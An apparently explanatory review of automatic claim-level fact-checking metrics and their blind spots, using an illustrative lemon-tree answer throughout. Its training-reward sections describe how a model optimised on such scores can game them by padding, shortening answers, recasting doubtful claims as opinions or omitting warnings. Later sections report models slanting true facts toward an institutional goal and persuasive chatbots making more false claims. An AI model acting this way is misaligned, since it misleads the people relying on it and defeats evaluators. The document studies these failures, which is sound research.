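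| FaStfact (2025) | Only verifiable claims | Whole web pages, for claims the model is unsure of | Precision and a target set for each answer |

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) developed their method on biographies, which consist mostly of specific statements. They assume that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally and that the source doesn't contradict itself. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. A language model split each biography into claims, freelancers corrected the lists, and others checked each claim against Wikipedia. This cost about $4 per biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5%.

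An unsupported claim is not always false. When Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims, only 13 contradicted a specific sentence in Wikipedia. Seven conflicted with the page as a whole, often because the claim, if true, should have appeared there but didn't. Five were subjective, and three were annotator errors. The score also counts irrelevant claims against a system. Without them, PerplexityAI would have scored about 85%.

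Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its precision by writing less, especially by stopping early, because statements near the end of a biography were less often supported than those near the beginning. B would score 100% if it contained only one of its seven true claims.

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) closes this loophole by also checking whether the text contains enough supported facts. It checks claims against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia, so it can handle more topics. Before checking the claims, it rewrites them to be self-contained and removes those it labels irrelevant. These extra steps make it expensive to run.

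Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) object in *VERISCORE* that FActScore and SAFE treat everything in a text as checkable. Their example is the sentence "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape", which no search can confirm. VeriScore extracts only claims about events and states in the real world, and ignores advice, opinions and fiction. It should leave out B's diagnosis of one particular tree, because no website can confirm it. A system that extracts everything could count the diagnosis as an eleventh claim and mark it unsupported, which would lower B's precision from 70% to 64%.

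*FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents its system as a cheaper and more accurate successor. The system extracts claims from long passages instead of single sentences. The model that extracts the claims also uses its memory to label each one as supported or not. If it assigns a high enough probability to its label, the system skips the search. For the remaining claims, the system downloads whole web pages and gives the verifier the most relevant parts. In a test of GPT-4o's answers, the labeling model apparently settled about two thirds of the claims from memory, so the accuracy of those checks was limited by its own knowledge.

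### F1@K and the price of brevity

SAFE's score, F1@K, combines precision with recall. Recall normally means the share of relevant facts that an answer includes, but nobody can list every relevant fact about lemon trees. SAFE therefore uses K, the number of supported facts a reader is assumed to want. If S is the number of supported claims and N the number of unsupported ones, then

precision P = S / (S + N)

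recall R = S / K, or 1 if S is greater than K

F1@K = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

At K = 4, A has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1, so it scores 1.00. B also has a recall of 1, but its precision is 0.7, so it scores 0.82. At K = 8, A's recall falls to 4/8 and its score falls to 0.67. B's recall is 7/8 and its score is 0.78.

| K | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
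| 8 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 21 | 0.32 | 0.45 |

The ranking changes between K = 5 and K = 6, so the choice of K determines whether the longer answer ranks higher. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that the tested models produced for each kind of prompt. The median was 11 for ordinary chatbot conversations, 32 for LongFact (a set of prompts on 38 topics) and 21 for questions that ask for a simple explanation. The lemon tree question is closest to the last kind, and at K = 21 the longer, less accurate answer scores clearly higher.

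F1@K can even reward guessing. As long as an answer has no more than K supported claims, its score is 2S divided by the sum of K and the total number of claims. Adding a claim then raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being true is more than half the current score. At K = 8, A scores 0.67, so any added claim with a better than one in three chance of being true would raise its expected score. A claim with a 50% chance would raise it to 0.69. Once an answer has more than K supported claims, adding another helps only if it is more likely to be true than the answer's average claim.

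Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favours longer outputs. In their tests, an earlier version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 56.0 on average and a later one 43.5. They attribute the drop to the later version's shorter answers, which averaged about 9 sentences, compared with 16 for the earlier version. A user who preferred the shorter answers could reasonably disagree with this ranking.

*HalluLens* (2025) reports a similar effect on LongFact. GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 95.0 at K = 64 to 66.4 at K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 at K = 64, which corresponds to roughly 39 supported facts per answer. That would be plenty for most readers. Such high values of K make more sense in the test than in ordinary use because SAFE's procedure adds a request for as many details and examples as possible to every prompt, as *FactAlign*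 (2024) explains.

Wan and colleagues criticise F1@K for ignoring verbosity, since an answer with far more than K supported facts loses nothing. Their version, F1@K′, sets a separate target for each answer and lowers recall when the number of supported claims is above or below it:

R = 2 / (1 + exp(γ × |S − K′|))

The parameter γ sets the strength of the penalty. K′ is the number of claims that annotators found in the same answer, so a longer answer gets a higher target. If B consisted of 40 true claims, K′ would be 40 and B would still score 1. The formula penalizes systems that extract too many or too few claims, but it doesn't account for how many claims the owner of the lemon tree wanted.

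### Agreement with human checkers

People largely agree when they check the same claims, at least simple ones. Two freelancers independently annotated a tenth of the FActScore biographies, and their agreement was 96% for InstructGPT's biographies, 90% for ChatGPT's and 88% for PerplexityAI's. In Song and colleagues' study, three annotators used the same search results to judge 50 claims from more varied texts, and all three agreed on 82% of the claims.

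The automatic systems are harder to assess. Min and colleagues report that their automatic version estimates a model's FActScore with an error of less than 2%. Mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in that average, so the system may judge fewer than 98% of individual claims correctly. Song and colleagues criticise SAFE because its method was tested only on FActScore's biographies. They showed three raters lists of claims from SAFE and VeriScore and asked which had more verifiable and less unverifiable content. The raters chose SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgements. VeriScore's verifier, a small open model, reached an F1 of 0.84 against the human labels.

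Wan and colleagues compared five systems on 400 answers to questions from five benchmarks. Ten annotators spent more than 500 hours correcting the claims and checking the verdicts. The human-based F1@K′ was 0.792, and all the older systems scored the answers much higher:

| System | F1@K′ | Difference from human-based score | Average error in number of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaStfact | 0.780 | −0.012 | 3.4 |
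| VeriScore | 0.899 | +0.107 | 7.3 |
| ExpertQA (FActScore's pipeline with Google Search) | 0.919 | +0.127 | 21.3 |
| SAFE | 0.960 | +0.168 | 14.3 |
| FacTool | 0.987 | +0.195 | 9.1 |

If these figures are right, a developer who used SAFE would have believed the answers were almost free of errors. But the comparison favours FaStfact, because the annotators started from FaStfact's output and corrected it. They would probably have arrived at a different list of claims if they had started from SAFE's. SAFE's 0.960 is also surprising, since the formula is supposed to penalise wrong claim counts and SAFE's counts were off by 14 on average. Another table in the paper gives the human-based score as 77.7% instead of 0.792, though that would not change the order.

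FaStfact's error is also much larger on some benchmarks than it is overall. On biographies it scored 0.677 when the human-based score was 0.522, and on the open-ended questions of HelloBench it scored 0.774 when people gave 0.889. Its average error across the five benchmarks is about 0.07, six times its overall error of 0.012. FaStfact may still be the best of the five methods, but it can't be relied on to be accurate to within about one percentage point on a particular kind of text.

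### How the splitting step changes the verdict

In its usual form, factual precision depends on the number of claims, so the same text can score differently when a different tool splits it into claims. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DnDScore*, demonstrate this on biographies that Min and colleagues collected from 12 language models. They kept the texts the same but varied how the system prepared the claims, and whether the verifier saw only the claim or also received its context separately, with an instruction about which part to check.

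| Preparation | Claims per text | Claim checked alone | Claim checked with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split only | 43.5 | 33.0% | 41.5% |
| Split, then add context to each claim | 43.5 | 46.0% | 46.4% |
| Add context to the sentence, then split | 45.5 | 44.6% | 61.5% |
| Split and add context in one step | 36.0 | 47.7% | 51.6% |

The biographies score as either one third or nearly two thirds accurate, depending on the method. The lowest score is probably too low, because a verifier can't confirm "He was a director" if the claim doesn't identify him. The highest may be too high, because added context can bring in facts that the verifier then counts as correct repeatedly. Wanner and colleagues tested for this by filtering out repeated and uninformative claims. This lowered the highest score only from 61.5% to 59.2%, so repetition explains little of the difference.

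Adding context to a claim can also change what the verifier checks. Wanner and colleagues describe a system that expands "He was a director" into "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director". The original claim is true of Tarantino, but the expanded one is false because the system added a wrong detail from elsewhere in the sentence.

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) tested whether splitting a text into claims helps. Each system had to decide whether each of 184 human-labeled ChatGPT answers was supported as a whole. In the table, F1 measures how well a system classified the answers and does not depend on K. Balanced accuracy is the average of a system's accuracy on supported answers and its accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing gives about 50%.

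| Verifier | Splitter | Claims per answer | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 1.0 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | VeriScore | 5.1 | 67.3% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | FActScore | 8.7 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| MiniCheck | None | 1.0 | 56.8% | 48.1% |
| MiniCheck | VeriScore | 5.1 | 59.0% | 67.6% |
| MiniCheck | FActScore | 8.7 | 56.3% | 67.5% |

FActScore's fine splitting of answers into claims made GPT-4o-mini a much worse verifier, but it raised F1 by 19 points for MiniCheck, a weaker one. The researchers conclude that splitting helps weak verifiers and harms strong ones. With FActScore's splitter, however, balanced accuracy fell slightly for MiniCheck too, so this result doesn't support their conclusion. The F1 gain may only mean that MiniCheck labelled more answers as supported, without getting better at telling good answers from bad ones.

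The researchers attribute the damage to a trade-off. Short claims are easier to check, but each additional claim gives the splitter, search or verifier another chance to fail. If a system judges each claim correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 60% chance of judging all ten claims in a text correctly. Bad splits seem to have caused much of the loss. When GPT-4o corrected FActScore's claims before the check, GPT-4o-mini's F1 rose from 54.3% to 70.6%, almost as high as without splitting.

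Metropolitansky and Larson tested four methods for splitting text into claims, including their own, Claimify, on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. They broke each sentence of the answers into pieces of information and checked whether the claims included the verifiable pieces and left out the rest.

| Splitter | Claims that follow from the text | Information handled correctly | Verifiable information included |
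|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.9% | 87.6% |
| The one-step method from DnDScore | 89.1% | 76.9% | 92.2% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 74.6% | 87.4% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 64.7% | 56.1% |

VeriScore's claims were almost always faithful to the text, but they left out 44% of the checkable information. If most of a text's errors were in the omitted part, its score would be too high. The one-step method covered more, but about one in nine of its claims didn't follow from the text. An LLM judge did the grading, and the researchers checked samples of its work. Claimify's developers designed the test, so an independent comparison might show a smaller lead for Claimify.

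Metropolitansky and Larson also measured how often missing context changes the verdict. From a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, a splitter might extract the claim "John Smith supports government regulations". A fact checker could then find that he opposes healthcare regulation and reject the claim, although the original sentence was right. For each claim, they wrote a second version with as much context as possible and checked both. The verdict changed for about 12% to 13% of claims, with little difference among the four splitters. Some of these changes may have come from different search results rather than the added context.

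A splitter can also hide an error by correcting it. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) describes a biography with a false statement about the actor Lanny Flaherty's birth. If the splitter substitutes the right date, the verifier approves a claim that the biography never made. Similarly, a splitter that changed B's "need water every day" to "need regular water" would raise B's precision from 70% to 80%.

Repetition is a more practical worry, because a writer can exploit it. Wan and colleagues inspected the 57 claims SAFE extracted from one 19-sentence answer and found problems with 39, many of them duplicates. Splitters that work sentence by sentence can't tell that a summary repeats the introduction. If B ended with a summary of its seven true claims and the system counted them again, B would have 14 supported claims out of 17. Its precision would rise from 70% to 82%, and its F1@K at K = 8 from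 0.78 to 0.90. The added length would raise both scores even though the owner of the lemon tree would learn nothing new and the three false claims would remain.

### When the search finds too little

A verifier can confirm a claim only if the search returns evidence for it. Song and colleagues' annotators checked 320 claims by language models against search results and judged 55% supported, 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, so most of the "errors" it reports are unconfirmed rather than contradicted. For example, after a long search, the researchers found no evidence for or against the claim that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era.

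Complex claims are the hardest to check this way. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence that says Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation. A search may confirm both the victory and the reputation without showing that the victory strengthened the reputation. Splitting the sentence makes both parts easy to check but drops the connection between them, which is one way a text can mislead even when each claim checked is true.

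Reading whole web pages helps when a search snippet is too short to verify a claim. According to Wan and colleagues, the average snippet has 24 words and the average page about 7,000. They tested the claim that the global smartphone market grew 27% annually from 2010 to 2015. VeriScore retrieved snippets with growth rates for other periods and returned "not enough evidence". FaStfact found a page with yearly sales and correctly rejected the claim.

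But the reasoning behind that verdict was poor. The verifier rejected the claim because growth had varied between 14% and 59% a year, which doesn't rule out an average of 27%. The sales figures imply an average of about 37%. If the claim had said 37%, the same reasoning would have led it to reject a true statement. The better evidence wouldn't have changed the score here either, because "refuted" and "not enough evidence" both count as unsupported.

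The choice of search engine may matter less on well-documented topics. *FactAlign* replaced Google Search with Wikipedia in SAFE's procedure on LongFact. Its counts of supported and unsupported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 and 0.82, respectively.

### Errors per claim and errors per answer

Anyone who publishes an error rate for a model must choose between counting wrong claims and counting answers with at least one wrong claim. On Wan and colleagues' leaderboard, FaStfact found support for about 91% of the claims in GPT-4o's answers, which had 12 claims on average. If the unsupported claims were spread at random, about seven in ten answers would contain at least one. The real share of such answers is probably lower, because unsupported claims cluster in certain kinds of text. FaStfact found support for 99% of GPT-4o's claims on LongFact but only 78% on biographies. GPT-4o is an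 old model, but the same arithmetic applies to newer ones.

The two rates also respond differently to padding. If B added ten safe statements, such as that lemons are yellow when ripe, its error rate per claim would fall from 30% to 15%, but it would still count as one answer with errors. However, the rate per answer counts B's three false claims the same as one, and it penalises long answers for having more claims that could be wrong. A reader needs both rates and the average number of claims to tell whether a model has become more accurate or only wordier.

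## What does claim-level checking miss?

Claim-level checking tests statements one at a time, so a text that contains only true statements gets a perfect score even if it leaves the reader with a false belief. Uninformative claims can also raise the score. Both weaknesses matter more once developers train models on such scores, because training favours whatever raises them.

### Leaving out the decisive fact

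Suppose an answer tells the owner of the lemon tree: "Yellow leaves can be a sign of nitrogen deficiency. This fertiliser contains nitrogen and costs only $8." If all of this is true, the answer's factual precision is 100%. But the answer doesn't mention that fertiliser can harm a tree with waterlogged roots, which she would want to know before using it. Factual precision can't count this omission as an error, and neither can the recall in F1@K, which only counts supported claims.

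*What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) examines misleading previews of news stories and finds that omission is by far the most common cause. The previews usually kept to the story's topic but changed what the story seemed to imply. Adding the missing background or condition often prevented the wrong inference. However, a checker needs the full story to find what is missing, and a system that searches for evidence on each claim separately has no comparable text to check against.

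*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested whether language models slant true information when they have a reason to. Each of its 160 invented scenarios presents three facts for and three against a decision, such as taking up a financial product. Twelve models summarised each scenario's six facts twice, once under neutral instructions and once in the role of an institution's employee with a goal such as increasing uptake.

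The models left out very few facts. Under the institutional goal, they included 98.9% of the favourable facts and 98.5% of the unfavourable ones, compared with 99.3% and 99.6% under neutral instructions. But they tended to move favourable facts ahead of unfavourable ones. Across all pairs of one favourable and one unfavourable fact, the share with the favourable fact first rose by about 11 percentage points on average.

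The wording also shifted in favour of the goal. For example, "just $8,900" makes a maximum of $8,900 sound small without changing the number, as "only" does for the $8 fertiliser. An LLM judge scored each statement 1 if its wording favoured the goal, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it worked against the goal. The average score rose by 0.20, with a statistically significant increase for all 12 models. The judge was a small model, Qwen3-8B, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The slant was strongest in scenarios about media, workplaces and finance, and close to zero for most models in legal ones. Checking whether each fact was true and present would have found almost nothing wrong in any of these scenarios.

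### An order that implies a false cause

Claim-level checking can miss false conclusions that readers draw from true sentences. Most readers of "The owner moved the tree indoors. Its leaves turned yellow." would conclude that the move harmed the tree, but both sentences would also be true if the leaves had turned yellow first and the owner had moved the tree to save it. According to *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026), fact checking should cover the inferences that readers would typically draw. In its example, a sentence about a fight and a break-up misleads if John had already decided to leave Marilyn before the fight.

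Splitting a text into claims can hide errors in how those claims are connected. Hu and colleagues inspected cases in which splitting had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and the errors they found included lost causal, comparative and contrastive links.

In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built MontageLie, a benchmark that tests how well checkers detect misleading order. They took 1,303 correct summaries of TV episodes and literary texts and had GPT-4o-mini list each summary's events in chronological order. A program shuffled each list, and GPT-4o-mini then wrote a new summary one event at a time, with instructions to treat each event as happening after the ones before it.

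In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. The altered version has her go out with John first, so this seems to provoke the violence. Two people checked 200 of the altered summaries. At every level of difficulty, they found that at least 96% had a different meaning from the original and at least 98% left the events themselves intact.

The easiest level reverses 80–90% of all pairs of events and the hardest only 5–15%. Each checker received the source text and scored both correct and altered summaries. The table gives the AUROC, here the chance that a correct summary scores higher than an altered one, in percent:

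| Checker | Easiest level | Hardest level | Average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| AlignScore (checks sentence by sentence) | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini (reads the whole summary) | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| DoveScore | 69.1 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

FActScore did no better than guessing, as expected when nearly every claim is still true. Having GPT-4o-mini read the whole summary helped, but it is a small, old model, and newer ones may do better.

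DoveScore is the method that Zheng and colleagues propose. It separates claims about events from descriptions, checks both kinds, and then compares the order of the confirmed events with their order in the source:

score = α × (share of event claims supported) × (share of event pairs in the right order) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions supported)

where α is the share of claims that concern events. Suppose the two sentences about moving the tree come with a third, "Lemon trees are evergreen." All three claims are true, but the only pair of events is in the wrong order. The score is 2/3 × 1 × 0 + 1/3 × 1, or 0.33, while the factual precision is 100%.

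DoveScore scores more than 8 points higher than earlier methods that split texts into parts. But it is only 1 point better than GPT-4o-mini given the whole summary, and slightly worse at the hardest level. Its formula is part of the problem, because a text with ten events has 45 pairs of events, so reversing two neighbouring events lowers the order term only to 0.98, even if readers think one caused the other.

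### Irrelevant figures, vague claims and opinions

Claim-level checking can miss a true claim that is on topic but doesn't support the conclusion. For example, an answer recommending a fertiliser for yellow leaves might say, "Eight in ten buyers of this fertiliser said they would buy it again." A search could confirm the figure, and precision would rise, but the figure doesn't show whether the fertiliser cures yellow leaves. SAFE removes claims it classifies as irrelevant, which should catch a remark about the vitamin C in lemons, but a figure about the right product is much harder to filter out.

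Claim-level checking can miss vague claims in two ways. A checker may leave out a claim as loose as "Many growers see good results within a reasonable time", or count it as supported once it finds a few satisfied growers. In an example from Hu and colleagues, FActScore's splitter extracts the claim "There are concerns about the aircraft's engine" from a text on a Russian fighter jet. One critical article would be enough to confirm that claim.

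Metropolitansky and Larson's Claimify drops a sentence if its meaning remains ambiguous in context, even if part of the sentence is clear enough to check. It dropped 2.4% to 5.4% of sentences for this reason, depending on the language model it used. It can also miss vagueness caused by missing information. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "The unemployment rate decreased in California", which names no period and is true for some years and false for others.

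Claim-level checking misses almost all opinions. "This is the best fertiliser for lemon trees, and any caring owner would use it" may do more to sell the product than any of the facts, but no search can prove it right or wrong. Metropolitansky and Larson's annotators labelled 6,490 sentences from Copilot's answers and found a factual claim in only 63% of them. Some of the others were presumably harmless, such as questions to the user. When a sentence mixes fact and opinion, Claimify rewrites it to keep only the fact.

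Leaving opinions out is reasonable, since a checker would have to invent a standard to verify them. But a reader who sees "100% supported" may assume the score covers the whole text. With VeriScore, it wouldn't even cover B's diagnosis. Publishing the share of sentences checked alongside the score would show readers how much of the text it covers.

### Padding with trivial claims

Repeated and obvious claims raise factual precision because each counts as much as a claim that was hard to get right. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by stating ten times that he is human.

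To measure the effect, they trained two models to write worthless biographies, one kind full of trivial facts and the other full of repetition. The models were Mistral 7B and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. The table gives the factual precision of these texts and of Mistral's ordinary biographies, with and without the correction that Jiang and colleagues propose:

| Text | FActScore | FActScore with CORE | SAFE | SAFE with CORE |
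|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Mistral, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% | 84.8% | 29.6% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% | 80.6% | 14.5% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% | 70.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% | 36.0% | 4.4% |

Without the correction, GPT-2 outscored Mistral's ordinary biographies by 28 points on FActScore just by writing things that are true of nearly everyone. Repeating facts worked less well for GPT-2, probably because a model has to get at least one fact about a person right before it can repeat it.

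CORE works between the splitting and the verification. It first gives each claim a weight that measures how surprising the claim is:

weight = −ln(probability of the claim, given facts that are true of almost any subject)

For biographies, these background facts include "this is a person" and "this person exists". A claim that is 90% likely given these facts has a weight of 0.1, and one that is 1% likely has a weight of 4.6. CORE then selects claims so that none implies another and their total weight is as high as possible. The verifier checks only the selected claims. If a text says that someone is a pilot and that he was the command module pilot of Apollo 11, CORE keeps only the more specific claim.

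CORE also prevents a model from gaining credit by listing every possibility. If a text says a coin landed both heads and tails, a splitter may extract "heads" and "tails" as separate claims, and one of them will be true. CORE keeps the combined claim, which is false, so the text scores 0% instead of 50%.

In another test, Jiang and colleagues planted errors in good biographies and then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the damaged biographies got higher FActScores than the originals, but this never happened with CORE.

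If a closing summary repeats B's seven true claims, B's precision rises from 70% to 82%. CORE should remove the repeats and bring the score back to 70%. It might not remove a remark that lemons are yellow when ripe, because that doesn't follow from a lemon tree being a plant. CORE would remove the remark only if it were on the list of background facts that a person or a language model prepares for each subject.

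Whether a claim is trivial also depends on the reader. CORE lowered the precision of Mistral's ordinary medical answers from 83.4% to 71.3%, a much larger drop than for biographies. It may have discarded basic true statements that are obvious to a doctor but not to a patient. Jiang and colleagues did not compare the results with human judgements of precision, and they warn that CORE can't prevent every way of inflating a score. It also doesn't address claims presented in a misleading order or a missing warning.

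### Factual precision as a training reward

A calibration reward like RLCR's needs questions with known answers. A claim-level check is attractive for training because it can score a long, open-ended response without a known answer to compare it with. But training on that score also rewards the model for exploiting gaps in the check.

Claim-level checking can miss when a model raises its precision by saying less. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers per question from Llama 3.1 8B and trained the model on the one with the highest precision. Average precision over six sets of questions rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

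A reward for detail can also encourage a model to pad its answer with correct but irrelevant facts. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. Almost all the rest of its detailed answer was a list of correct facts about immigration law rather than about Wildes.

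They therefore used a reward with three terms:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × ln(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats the original model's answer, otherwise 0)

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims VeriScore extracts. The first term is nearly the same as precision, the second rewards detail, and the third is meant to keep the answer relevant and useful. The original Llama model determines the third term by comparing the new answer with one of its own. The first term is 4/5, or 0.80, for answer A and 7/11, or 0.64, for answer B.

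The researchers trained versions with different weights. GPT-4o judged how often each version's answers beat the original model's:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
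| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Surprisingly, the precision reward alone did not make the answers less detailed, possibly because of the extra 1 in its denominator. Chen and colleagues added the 1 to avoid dividing by zero, but it also penalises short answers. An answer consisting of one true claim scores 1/2, while an answer consisting of 50 true claims scores 50/51.

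Adding the detail term raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but the win rate fell to 36.9% because the answers contained more general statements that were true but irrelevant to the question. The relevance term largely corrected this, with precision less than 2 points lower than with the precision reward alone. With a heavy weight on detail, the problem partly returned.

The version that Chen and colleagues chose as their main model won 54.4% of comparisons on average, with 65.2% on LongFact, 59.8% on biographies, and only 47% to 53% on the other four sets. Its answers were much more accurate than the original model's and, on most kinds of question, about as well liked.

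The relevance term also brings an LLM judge back into the reward, and persuasive cues can sway its verdicts. In another comparison from the same paper, GPT-4o preferred the answers of QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, to those of the ordinary Qwen 2.5 32B in 68.0% of cases, although QwQ's precision was 13 points lower. QwQ's answers contained more supported claims, so the preference was not necessarily a mistake, but such a judge can't reliably protect accuracy by itself.

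Padding can still raise this reward. If VeriScore counted the repeated claims in B's closing summary, the first term would rise from 0.64 to 14/18, or 0.78. That increase is larger than the whole relevance bonus of 0.1. A filter like CORE could prevent it.

A model could also avoid the check by rephrasing doubtful claims as opinions. VeriScore counts "Lemon trees need water every day" as an unsupported claim, but it doesn't score "I'd water it every day" because that is advice. With this change, the owner would still overwater her tree, but B's first term would rise from 7/11 to 7/10.

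Omission may be the most serious gap, because the reward can encourage it. Adding a claim raises the first term on average only if the chance that the search confirms it exceeds the term's current value. Suppose A could add the true warning that fertiliser may harm waterlogged roots, and the search has a 60% chance of finding support for it. A's first term would fall from 0.80 to an average of 0.77, and even the heavier detail term would add back only about 0.01. A's expected reward is therefore higher without the warning, unless including it makes A win the comparison with the original model's answer.

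These gaps would not show up in the published precision figures, because Chen and colleagues used VeriScore for both training and testing. They did use different models for the extraction and verification, but they acknowledge that the model may have adapted to the quirks of this method, and that human checking was too expensive.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward that uses a checklist of facts prepared in advance for each question. This could penalise omissions if whoever prepares the checklist knows which facts matter to the person asking. A checklist for "Why are my lemon tree's leaves turning yellow?" might well include nitrogen deficiency but omit the danger of fertilising a waterlogged tree. The reward also penalises excessive length, which should discourage padding. But it includes a score from a model of human preferences to keep answers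 readable, so a confident tone or tidy formatting could again earn credit that the facts don't justify.

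## What has fact checking found in persuasive AI text?

Researchers who fact-check persuasive AI text find that most of its claims are accurate. But in the largest of these experiments, the versions that changed minds most also tended to have a larger share of inaccurate claims. Other experiments suggest that readers hardly notice the difference.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale, talked with a chatbot that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The experiments covered 707 positions and 19 models. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or presenting facts and evidence. They measured persuasion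 as the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from about 91,000 conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 to 100, and scores above 50 counted as accurate. By this measure, 81% of the claims were accurate.

Two professional fact-checkers rated 198 messages to test the automatic checker, GPT-4o. Their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy. This agreement is good, but it may be lower on ordinary messages. The researchers chose messages spread evenly from very inaccurate to very accurate, and it is easier to agree on such a sample than on one where most messages are largely right. All 198 messages also came from a single model, and the checker could still be too lenient or too strict overall despite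 the high correlation.

### Number of claims, persuasion and accuracy

The facts-and-evidence strategy was the most effective, shifting opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the chatbot was only told to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight strategies, the number of claims correlated with persuasion at 0.76, though the 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more opinion change. If that also held for written advice, answer B's six extra claims about lemon trees would be associated with about 1.8 points more.

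Accuracy often moved in the opposite direction. With the facts-and-evidence strategy, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With the other strategies it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. Other changes had these effects, in percentage points:

| Change | Persuasion | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| A reward model picks the most persuasive of several replies (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
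| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Instruction to use fabricated information (Llama 405B) | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The second row shows that accuracy can rise without a loss of persuasion, so the trade-off is a tendency rather than a law.

A conversation can contain more accurate claims even when a smaller share of its claims is accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues picked out the conversations they predicted would be most persuasive. These moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. They contained 22.1 claims instead of 5.6, and 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate instead of 16.0%. Participants in these conversations therefore received roughly 15 or 16 accurate claims, about three times the average of 5, and 6 or 7 inaccurate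 ones, about seven times the average of 1.

### What the correlations show about cause

Because the researchers assigned the strategies at random, we can conclude that asking for facts made the chatbots more persuasive. We are less sure that the number of claims was the reason, because the researchers didn't assign that number at random. A chatbot that has to supply facts may also argue more specifically or stay closer to the topic.

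It is even less clear that the false claims made the text more persuasive. A model that has to produce 25 facts may run out of facts it knows well and start to get things wrong, in which case the inaccuracy would be a by-product of making many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues favour this explanation because instructing the model to fabricate did not increase persuasion, and conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the regression accounted for the total number of claims.

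The first reason is weak, because the instruction raised the inaccurate share by only 2.5 points. A comparison between two arms with nearly the same accuracy can't establish that AIs are equally persuasive when they tell the truth and when they lie, which is how Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* summed up the research.

### Elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned participants to talk with a chatbot that campaigned for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The US experiment had 2,306 participants, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and the Canadian and Polish experiments had about 1,500 and 2,100, according to Scientific American. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

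David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the models mostly stuck to the facts, but those arguing for right-leaning candidates made far more inaccurate claims. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports this pattern in all three countries. It appeared even though the models were explicitly told to be truthful (Nature Asia, 2025).

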